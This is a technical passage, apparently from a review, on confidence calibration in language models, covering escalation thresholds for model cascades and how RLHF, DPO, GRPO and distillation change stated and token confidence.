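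| After 0/1 training on HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The model's stated confidence and its token probabilities are almost equally miscalibrated. With 63% accuracy, an ECE of 0.36 or 0.37 is about what a model would get by giving nearly every answer a confidence of 0.99. But the token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while stated confidence does no better than chance. Some information about uncertainty therefore survived the training but was not reflected in the stated confidence.

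The result has limits. The base model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54 before training, so the 0/1 reward destroyed little useful signal. The token probabilities were measured only in the trained model, so it is unknown how much better they might have ranked answers before training. Their AUROC averaged 0.60 on six other datasets. A linear classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations to predict whether HotpotQA answers were right reached only 0.55, so the information is easier to extract from some places than others. An operator who could see only the generated text would have had no usable signal from this model's stated confidence, even though its token probabilities carried a better one.

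## Theory: what a router needs from a confidence score

A router uses a confidence score to decide whether to accept an answer or pay for another one. How good the score has to be depends on how harmful an error is, how much the second answer costs, and how much better it is likely to be.

### When escalation is worth its cost

Suppose the small model's answer to a query has a probability $p_1$ of being right, and the larger model's answer (or an employee's) would have a probability $p_2$. A wrong answer costs $E$, in money or in some measure of harm, and escalating costs $k$. Accepting the small model's answer then has an expected cost of $(1-p_1)E$, while escalating has an expected cost of $k + (1-p_2)E$. Escalation is worthwhile when

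$$(p_2 - p_1)\,E > k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_2 - p_1 > \frac{k}{E}.$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule has a lower expected cost. The same rule applies when the operator has a fixed number of escalations instead of a price for each, in which case the operator escalates the queries with the largest $p_2 - p_1$ until that number is reached.

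In the support example, suppose an employee is right 98% of the time and each handover costs \$2. If a wrong answer costs the shop \$25, then $k/E = 0.08$ and the system should escalate whenever $p_1$ is below 0.90. If a wrong answer costs \$5, the threshold falls to 0.58. If it costs \$250, the threshold rises to 0.972, so the headset question would go to the employee even if the confidence score of 0.97 were accurate.

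The cost of an error is often the hardest of these numbers to find. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put dollar prices on errors, delays and abstentions. In their medical diagnosis example, they multiply a \$500,000 malpractice payout by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, to get \$333 per error. This is the doctor's expected legal cost and leaves out most of the harm to patients, so the true cost is probably much higher.

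Even if an error costs only \$333, a \$0.10 escalation is worthwhile when the larger model is 0.03 percentage points more likely to be right. When errors are this expensive, a cascade can save very little, and Zellinger and Thomson advise using the most powerful model for every query. Confidence-based routing is more useful when escalation is expensive compared with an error, as it often is when a person has to handle the query.

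### Chow's rule and selective classification

If the second answer is always right, then $p_2 = 1$ and the rule becomes $p_1 < 1 - k/E$, so the only probability the router needs is the small model's chance of being right. Chow (1970) derived this rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Under it, a system should reject a case when the probability of its best guess is below a threshold.

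The rule also covers abstention, with $k$ as the loss from giving no answer. Under an open rubric that deducts $L$ points per error, abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores $1+L$ points less, so the rule gives the same threshold as the rubric, $1 - 1/(1+L) = L/(1+L)$.

Researchers call a model combined with such a rule a selective classifier. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare these systems with an ideal one that accepts all of its right answers before any wrong ones. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all questions, the ideal system's accuracy at coverage $c$ is

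$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The selective-classification gap is the difference between the real system's accuracy and the accuracy it would have if it ranked its answers perfectly by correctness and answered the same share of questions. Part of the gap comes from questions whose answers are inherently unpredictable, and part from poor ranking, which a better confidence score could improve.

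### A thousand queries

Suppose a small model answers 1,000 queries and gets 800 right. A larger model gets 95% of whatever it receives right, and the operator can afford 200 escalations. Consider two possible confidence signals:

- **Signal A** gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.99, of which 740 are right, and 200 answers a confidence of 0.90, of which 60 are right.
- **Signal B** gives all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.99.

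| Policy | Small-model answers kept | Right among those | Right from the larger model | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A, threshold 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Signal B, 200 escalated at random | 800 | 640 | 190 | 830 |
| Signal A, threshold 0.95 | 800 | 740 | 190 | 930 |
| Perfect ranking | 800 | 800 | 190 | 990 |

Signal A has an AUROC of 0.81 and Signal B has an AUROC of 0.5. Their calibration errors are almost the same (ECE of 0.172 and 0.190), yet the system answers 100 more queries correctly with Signal A than with Signal B.

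An operator could easily choose a threshold of 0.8, since the escalation rule gives $0.95 - 0.15 = 0.80$ when $k/E = 0.15$. But the rule requires the true chance of being right, and the answers to the 200 queries that Signal A scores at 0.90 are right only 30% of the time. The system keeps all 200 because their score is above the threshold, although escalating them would raise their accuracy by 65 percentage points.

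Moving the threshold to 0.95 fixes this. Recalibration would also fix it by mapping 0.99 to 0.925 and 0.90 to 0.30, so that the original threshold of 0.80 works. Both have the same effect because inflation that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the order in which a router escalates. Rabanser and Papernot note more generally that a correction that keeps this order can't change which answers a system accepts at a given coverage.

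Neither fix works on Signal B, because both would leave all its scores tied. The operator could pick 200 queries at random, but that ignores the signal.

Confidence scores clustered near the maximum can still be useful if they have enough decimal places. Scores between 0.991 and 0.999 may rank answers well, but rounding them to whole percentages would turn most of them into ties. Some forms of recalibration also create ties. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification because the choice among tied answers becomes effectively random.

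Signal A also has 60 errors at 0.99 confidence, which account for the whole difference between 930 right answers and the ideal 990. No threshold can escalate them without also escalating the 740 right answers at the same confidence. At 80% coverage, Signal A's accepted answers are 92.5% accurate, compared with 100% for the ideal system and 80% for a random choice.

Catching the confident errors requires a signal that contains different information. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, consistently reduced ECE but barely changed the selective-classification gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Their main experiments did not cover language models.

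### When the larger model fails on the same queries

The example assumes that the larger model is right 95% of the time on any query, so $p_2$ is constant and escalation helps most on the queries with the lowest $p_1$. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the small model's confidence is then enough for routing, provided it ranks the queries correctly.

In practice, a query that is hard for a small model is often hard for a larger one too. A formula that Zellinger and Thomson prove shows the effect on a two-model cascade. Let $D$ be 1 if the system escalates a query and 0 otherwise, let $d$ be the share of queries it escalates, and let $e_S$ and $e_L$ be the two models' error rates over all queries. The cascade's error rate is

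$$e = (1-d)\,e_S + d\,e_L + \mathrm{Cov}(D, \mathrm{err}_L) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, \mathrm{err}_S).$$

The first two terms are the error rate under random escalation. The last term is the benefit of escalating queries that the small model gets wrong, and the third is the loss from escalating queries that the larger model also gets wrong.

For Signal A at a threshold of 0.95, random escalation would give an error rate of $0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17$. The small model's covariance is $0.14 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.10$, and the larger model's is zero. Subtracting the small model's covariance gives the cascade an error rate of $0.17 - 0.10 = 0.07$, which matches the 930 right answers.

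Suppose the larger model still gets 950 of the 1,000 queries right, but all 50 of its errors are among the 200 queries on which the small model has low confidence. Its covariance is $0.05 - 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, and the cascade gets 890 right. The advantage over random escalation falls from 100 answers to 60, even though the small model's confidence is unchanged and its AUROC is still 0.81.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a similar result in terms of AUROC. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, the gain in accuracy over random escalation in a two-model cascade is

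$$a_S(1-a_S)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_S - \tfrac12\right) - a_L(1-a_L)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_L - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $a_S$ and $a_L$ are the models' accuracies. Both AUROCs use the small model's confidence. The first measures how well it ranks the small model's own answers, and the second how well it happens to rank the larger model's. In the original example, the gain is $0.16 \times 0.3125 = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points. When the larger model's errors are all among the low-confidence queries, $\mathrm{AUROC}_L$ rises from 0.5 to 0.92 and the gain falls to 3 points.

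Bouchard also ran simulations with artificial scores that always had an AUROC of about 0.9 for the model that produced them. He varied how much the scores reflected difficulty shared with other models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gain over random escalation fell from 4.5 to 1.4 percentage points as the shared part grew to its maximum. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 3.9 to −1.1, which is worse than escalating at random. The scores were built from known outcomes, so the simulation shows that shared difficulty can reduce the gain, but not how much of it real scores contain.

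In the example with shared errors, escalating the low-confidence queries is still the best choice. Escalating the least confident queries first is a mistake only if the larger model's accuracy drops more steeply than the small model's as queries get harder. Suppose that on 200 very hard queries the small model is right 10% of the time and the larger one 15%, while on 200 easier queries the figures are 50% and 95%. Escalating the very hard queries adds 10 right answers, and escalating the easier ones adds 90. A router that starts with the lowest confidence would escalate the very hard queries first, even if the confidence scores were perfectly calibrated.

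Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrate this kind of failure with image classifiers in three settings:

- **The larger model is a specialist.** They trained it on every dog image in a large collection but only 2% or 4% of the other images. Confidence-based escalation also sent it pictures of other things, on which it did badly.
- **The labels are noisy.** They assigned random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could do well on those classes, but low confidence kept triggering escalation.
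- **The mix of cases changes.** They trained both models on data in which some classes were rare, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, which the small model's confidence didn't reflect.

In all three settings, a small additional network, trained to predict from the first model's output whether the second would do better, improved the results. The network brought little or no benefit when both models were good generalists, and in one test it overfitted its training data.

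There is some evidence that language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they are more likely to pick the same wrong answer if both are accurate or both come from the same developer. This suggests caution about building a cascade from one developer's small and large models, and about treating their agreement as independent confirmation. The finding doesn't directly measure how often the larger model fails on queries the small one escalates.

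A second, lower threshold can avoid spending money on hopeless queries. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) describes a cascade in which a model answers if its confidence is high, escalates if it is moderate and abstains if it is very low. In the example with a hopeless group, abstaining on that group would free all 200 escalations for the queries where the larger model helps. The score must then also separate very low chances of being right from moderate ones, which a single threshold doesn't require.

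### The errors that get through

A confidence filter catches only low-confidence errors. Before routing, 60 of the small model's 200 errors under Signal A have a confidence of 0.99. After escalation at a threshold of 0.95, 70 errors remain, those 60 and 10 from the larger model. Confident errors therefore rise from 30% of the total to 86%, and an employee who reviews only the low-confidence cases will miss them.

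Even if confidence scores are unbiased on average, a threshold can select the answers whose scores are too high, which makes the accepted answers look better than they are. Suppose every answer has an 80% chance of being right, but the model reports 0.7 for a random half of them and 0.9 for the rest. Its average confidence of 0.8 is correct. A threshold of 0.85 accepts only the answers marked 0.9, which are still right 80% of the time, so errors are twice as common as the score implies.

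A low ECE doesn't rule this out. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.60 to 900 answers, of which 540 are right, and 0.99 to another 100, of which 80 are right. The first group is perfectly calibrated. The second is overconfident by 0.19 but makes up only a tenth of the total, so the ECE is $0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.019$. A router with a threshold of 0.9 accepts only the second group, where its operator would expect one error but get 20.

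A router's users therefore need confidence scores to be calibrated on the answers the router accepts. An operator can estimate this calibration by checking a random sample of accepted answers, including those with the highest confidence. The larger model needs a separate check on the queries it receives, since these may be harder than benchmark queries.

Small errors in confidence also compound when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent must get five steps right, and each succeeds or fails independently. If it reports 0.95 confidence in each step, the implied chance of success is $0.95^5 = 0.77$. If its true accuracy per step is 0.85, the actual chance is $0.85^5 = 0.44$. The gap grows from 10 percentage points at each step to 33 for the whole task.

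A threshold of 0.9 at every step wouldn't stop this agent, because each step has a stated confidence of 0.95. Even if those confidences were accurate, the chance of completing the whole task would be only 0.77. For that chance to reach 0.95, each step would need an accuracy of about 0.99.

Real steps are rarely independent. With a true accuracy of 0.85 per step, the chance of completing all five steps could be as high as 0.85 if the errors always occur in the same tasks, or as low as 0.25 if no task ever has more than one error. An operator can't work out the actual chance from the confidence of individual steps and has to measure how often whole tasks succeed.

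### Why a threshold may not transfer

The best threshold depends on how the score relates to accuracy, how good the larger model is, how much harm errors do and how much escalations cost.

Suppose the developer updates the small model in the 1,000-query example, and the new version gives the same answers but has a confidence of 0.96 wherever the old version had 0.90. The ranking is unchanged, but the old threshold of 0.95 no longer escalates any queries, and the number of right answers drops from 930 to 800. If the new version instead had a confidence of 0.94 wherever the old one had 0.99, the same threshold would escalate all 1,000 queries, five times what the operator can afford. Further training can cause shifts like these, because right-or-wrong rewards can raise token confidence much more than accuracy.

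The same score can also correspond to different accuracy in different tasks and languages. Whole-answer probabilities tend to be lower for tasks with longer answers and for languages whose words the model splits into more tokens. Suppose English answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are right 90% and 80% of the time, while answers in another language with the same scores are right 70% and 50% of the time. A threshold of 0.85, chosen on English data, would let through three times as many errors per accepted answer in the other language. The scores rank answers correctly within each language but not across the two, so the threshold would also accept answers in the other language that are right 70% of the time while rejecting English answers that are right 80% of the time.

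Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. If a model overestimates its accuracy on one class and underestimates it on another, a single threshold accepts too many cases from the first and too few from the second, and moving it to correct one error worsens the other. Setting a separate threshold for each class can correct this. In their tests on aerial and satellite-type images of farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rejection rate they report. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

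Choosing new thresholds won't help if the ranking has deteriorated. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on increasingly corrupted images, and a cancer detector on images from a different hospital. As the test data moved further from the training data, accuracy on accepted cases fell further below the ideal, and the systems became "over-confidently wrong".

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a router that sets a separate threshold for each combination of task and model, using 500 labelled examples for each. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that can bound error rates without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The paper's stated guarantee is that the system will accept an inadequate answer on at most 5% of queries. That figure is an average over all queries, so the rate for a particular type of query could be higher. The guarantee also requires new queries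 to come from the same mix as the labelled examples.

The procedure they describe doesn't appear to support that guarantee. It sets the threshold so that about 95% of adequate answers pass, which limits unnecessary escalation but not the number of bad answers accepted. With Signal A, only 92.5% of the right answers have a confidence of 0.99, so the threshold would have to drop to 0.90 for 95% of them to pass. The system would then accept all 1,000 answers, including the 200 wrong ones.

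Guo and colleagues measured a violation rate of 4.2% in their own tests, but with 500 examples the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 6.6%. When they moved the system to a different domain, the rate rose to 8.1%. They recommend treating the thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system in use, and they recalibrate after each round of retraining.

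## Training experiments: how post-training changes confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains some of the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. It plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy before and after post-training. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration worse. Both versions got the same average score on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI did not disclose its training method, so it is impossible to say which part of post-training was responsible.

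Overconfidence also varies widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

Post-training can make a model's confidence less accurate, but this is sometimes easy to correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) largely corrected an RLHF model's token confidence by adjusting a single temperature. A temperature above 1 spreads the model's answer probabilities more evenly.

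The earlier example of a 0/1 reward with a KL weight of 0.05 shows why temperature scaling can work. Training raised token confidence from 0.40 to 0.83 on one set of questions and from 0.50 to 0.55 on another, which reversed their order. A temperature of 8 lowers these values to 0.40 and 0.46, which restores the correct order and brings both close to the true accuracy. The correction depends on the small probabilities the model still assigns to other answers, so it can't help if training has pushed those to zero. An operator who sees only stated confidence can't apply it.

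### From base model to chat model

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured token confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. A router with that threshold would accept every answer at or above 0.95, and the last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of those answers that are wrong.

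| Model (base → post-trained) | Accuracy | ECE | Errors at 0.95 or more | Error rate at 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
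| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors grew 10- to 35-fold, but this is partly because the post-trained models gave high confidence to more answers, both right and wrong. The error rate among accepted answers rose three- to tenfold, which is still a serious problem for a router. At a threshold where about one accepted answer in 30 was wrong with the base models, between one in ten and one in four would be wrong after post-training.

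After post-training, token confidence still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In the post-trained Mistral-7B, 45% of right answers had a token confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 11% of wrong ones. Agreement between repeated answers was less informative. The researchers measured it with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread. Its AUROC was 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on post-trained ones, which is about chance. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

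Some of the difference comes from the prompt. Base models usually need a few worked examples before the question, while chat models are designed for a conversation format. Huang and colleagues also gave the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of training.

| Confident errors | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt |
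|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase, but these counts don't support that. With the plain prompt, about half of the increase remains for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. The counts also differ between experiments. The post-trained Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors in the first table and 924 in the second, so the exact multiples are unreliable, although confident errors increase after post-training in every comparison.

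Simple fixes at inference time removed few of these confident errors. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers tried repeated sampling, rejecting answers with spread-out token probabilities, and a decoding method that contrasts predictions from different layers of the network. Each kept at least 97% of the right answers, but the best removed only 8.3% of the confident errors. Asking the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of the confident errors but also lost about a third of the right answers.

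### Preference training

Chat models have usually been through several kinds of training, so comparing one with its base model doesn't show the effect of each. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined RLHF separately by comparing two models whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers, with versions that had also received preference training. After each answer to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model had to state its confidence from 0 to 10. The preference-trained models gave mostly high scores, while the SFT models used a fairly wide range.

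To find out why, they tested the reward models on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a collection in which one answer of each pair is marked as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to the end of each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. Adding a high confidence score to the worse answer and a low one to the better answer made the reward models pick the worse answer much more often.

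This bias is a plausible cause of overconfidence, but the evidence linking it to the trained models' overconfidence is incomplete. In the standard training run with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, the prompts did not include an instruction to give confidence scores, so the model's responses would rarely have contained one for the reward model to favour. The model's stated confidence still got worse, with a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than the SFT model, even though accuracy generally improved. If the reward model was responsible, it probably rewarded something related, such as assured wording.

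A second experiment by Leng and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the reward model's preferences affect stated confidence when training prompts ask for it. They fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence scores on good answers and low confidence scores on bad ones, then repeated PPO with prompts that asked for confidence. The resulting model was better calibrated than one trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. Compared with standard PPO, the corrected reward model lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

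They also tried a version that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, $\Delta r$ a running average of such rewards and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta r)(s - 0.5).$$

This rewards high confidence on better-than-average answers and low confidence on the rest. But it is linear in $s$, so the best policy is to state 1 whenever the model expects an above-average reward and 0 otherwise. Unlike the Brier score, it gives the model no incentive to state 0.7 when its answer has a 70% chance of being correct. It lowered ECE in the paper's tests because the models had been stating high confidence on almost every answer.

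The reward models' bias may come from human raters. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and the preference data behind them. They identified RLHF as a key contributor to overconfidence and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Raters who mark down hedges push a model towards plain statements, which are enough to make a wrong answer look like a right one. Raters can do this without liking emphasis. "It's Nouakchott", for example, contains no hedge, but also no emphatic phrase such as "I'm 100% certain". This finding is therefore weaker than the claim that "raters reward confidence", which is how people sometimes summarise it.

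Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant, and its derivative is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

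This derivative is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap always reduces the loss. Its magnitude falls from $0.5\beta$ at the start to $0.018\beta$ when $\beta\Delta = 4$, but never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model lacks the relevant facts, it widens the gap by making its final scores more extreme, which also raises its confidence on other questions. The derivative alone doesn't prove this, because it concerns only the two answers in a training pair, not new questions.

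In their experiment, the effect depended on how long the training ran. A post-trained Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before DPO and 1,630 after one pass through the preference data. After eight passes it made 2,409, its accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%, and its ECE had risen from 0.282 to 0.391. When the researchers capped the gap that DPO can reward, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. After a single pass, the cap made almost no difference to ECE (0.279 against 0.282). Unlimited growth of the gap therefore seems to explain overconfidence better after many passes of DPO than after one.

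The starting model may matter too. Nakkiran and colleagues followed one Mistral-7B lineage through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference training with DPO, using agreement between samples as the confidence signal. The base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Their DPO run started from an SFT model, whereas Huang and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B that had already been through post-training and was badly overconfident.

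### Right-or-wrong rewards

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, with eight samples per problem. The model's confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, which fits the linear argument. The variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a drop in standard deviation from about 0.08 to 0.03). The scores were therefore approaching saturation, although the study doesn't report whether they became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

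Overconfidence, measured by positive calibration error (PCE), rose from 0.312 to 0.362. PCE is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The paper defines both token confidence and stated confidence but doesn't make clear which one these figures describe. Token confidence is a product over every token in the response, which for a full mathematical solution would normally be far below 0.88. The figures may therefore describe stated confidence, or the probability of the final answer alone. If so, the experiment gives weaker support to the linear argument, which is about the probability of the answers themselves.

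*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. The researchers, most of them then at Amazon, trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO and separately with SFT on answering multiple-choice questions and classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision, such as "B" or "unsafe". GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test set.

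But the model's confidence did not become more realistic. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. The table shows this sum for CommonsenseQA, in percentage points.

| Model | Before: accuracy + ECE | After GRPO: accuracy + ECE | After SFT: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5 + 29.9 = 97.4 | 73.7 + 24.4 = 98.1 | 68.6, 7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0 + 21.0 = 98.0 | 81.8 + 17.0 = 98.8 | 79.1, 8.8 |
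| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 + 16.8 = 97.3 | 83.8 + 14.8 = 98.6 | 81.3, 6.0 |

The models' confidence was close to 1 on nearly every answer before training and slightly higher afterwards. ECE fell because accuracy rose by three to six points while confidence could barely rise, an explanation Yaldiz and colleagues also give. An operator who saw only the lower ECE might think the scores had become more useful, even though nearly all of them were still close to 1.

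The SFT models were much better calibrated than the GRPO models, including on test sets from other sources, but their accuracy improved less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the SFT models learned to give the decision straight away, while the GRPO models reasoned in writing first. Reasoning first can push the probability of the decision token close to 1, even when the reasoning is poor.

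The researchers confirmed this by sampling 64 responses per question from the models before training. Between 94.6% and 99.9% had a decision-token probability above 0.99. They conclude that reinforcement learning has no well-calibrated responses to favour. A plain 0/1 reward wouldn't favour such responses even if they existed, because it gives a correct answer the same reward whatever its confidence. For an operator, this means that the probability of the last token after a chain of reasoning mostly measures whether the model has copied its own conclusion.

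In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), also at Amazon, come closer to a fair comparison by training Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data from seven tasks, for 1,600 steps each. They measured confidence on classification tasks by the probability of the chosen label. On mathematics and trivia, they used a form of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

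| Qwen3-4B, average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The averages don't show this for GRPO, which improved ECE and hardly changed AUROC. DPO also improved ECE, but it made confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, especially on GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. A router that uses confidence might therefore perform worse after DPO, despite the better ECE.

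The training data behind the strong SFT result included the self-evaluation questions as well as the tasks, so the model practised judging whether its answers were right. The model had also already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a later round of SFT can repair confidence, but not that ordinary fine-tuning on good answers would do so.

SFT made confidence thresholds more useful. In one test, the system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the rate from about 2% to 84%, so the operator could choose almost any balance between the number of lookups and accuracy.

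Results from models that answer questions about pictures also suggest that fine-tuning need not hurt calibration. In *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), these models had higher average confidence and accuracy after fine-tuning, and their calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. The study covers a different kind of model and doesn't involve a 0/1 reward, so it provides little evidence about RLVR.

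*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) challenges this more directly. It found that models trained to reason at length state their confidence better than comparable models without that training. This is compatible with saturated decision tokens, because a model that tries several approaches and gets conflicting results can take the conflict into account when it states a number, even if its final answer token has a probability near 1. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of writing a longer answer, so it doesn't show that right-or-wrong rewards by themselves improve stated confidence.

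### Distillation

Developers can also train a student model on a teacher model's output, which is called distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a variant in which the same model serves as both student and teacher, but the teacher is also given extra information, such as a correct solution or feedback on an attempt.

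Suppose the model gets a problem right on three of eight attempts. The teacher is given the solution, so it is almost always right and can justifiably write "Confidence: 0.99". The student is trained to match the teacher's stated confidence as well as its reasoning, but it won't have the solution when deployed. It therefore learns to state a level of confidence that is justified only for the teacher.

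Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If the extra information helps the teacher, the teacher is more likely on average to be right than the student, so the student's confidence target is too high. The proof covers only the target, so how closely the student approaches it has to be measured.

The proposed remedy changes only the confidence statement. The developer samples several answers from the student without giving it the extra information, checks them and calculates the share that are right, which is 0.375 in the example. That number replaces the original confidence in both the student's text and the information given to the teacher, and distillation then proceeds as usual.

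The table shows average stated confidence for two distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO. The figures in brackets are average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDFT with remedy | SDPO | SDPO with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.897 (+58.7) | 0.972 (+48.1) | 0.382 (−11.8) | 0.935 (+12.9) | 0.770 (−3.3) |
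| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (+32.4) | 0.996 (+32.0) | 0.699 (−0.7) | 0.973 (+31.1) | 0.652 (−5.7) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 0.831 (+49.3) | 0.882 (+43.0) | 0.529 (+8.1) | 0.949 (+31.9) | 0.867 (+22.7) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 (+36.7) | 0.981 (+30.5) | 0.891 (+17.0) | 0.985 (+30.5) | 0.786 (+11.0) |

Ordinary distillation raised stated confidence in every case, as the argument predicts. But it raised accuracy more, so the overconfidence gap shrank in every case. On science questions, SDPO cut Qwen3-8B's gap from 59 points to 13. Seven of the eight gaps were still above 30 points after ordinary distillation, so the claim that distillation traps models in severe overconfidence is fair for most of these results.

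The remedy removed most of the gap for Qwen3-8B and a smaller part of it for Olmo-3-7B. It overcorrected on science questions with SDFT, leaving Qwen3-8B underconfident by 12 points. Accuracy, calculated by subtracting each gap from the average confidence, was never more than half a point lower with the remedy. The researchers say that methods that add a calibration penalty to the reward, by contrast, tend to reduce accuracy.

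The new target is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't teach a model to distinguish its right answers to that question from its wrong ones. It can still teach the model that one question is harder than another, which is mainly what a router needs.

### Before, during and after reasoning

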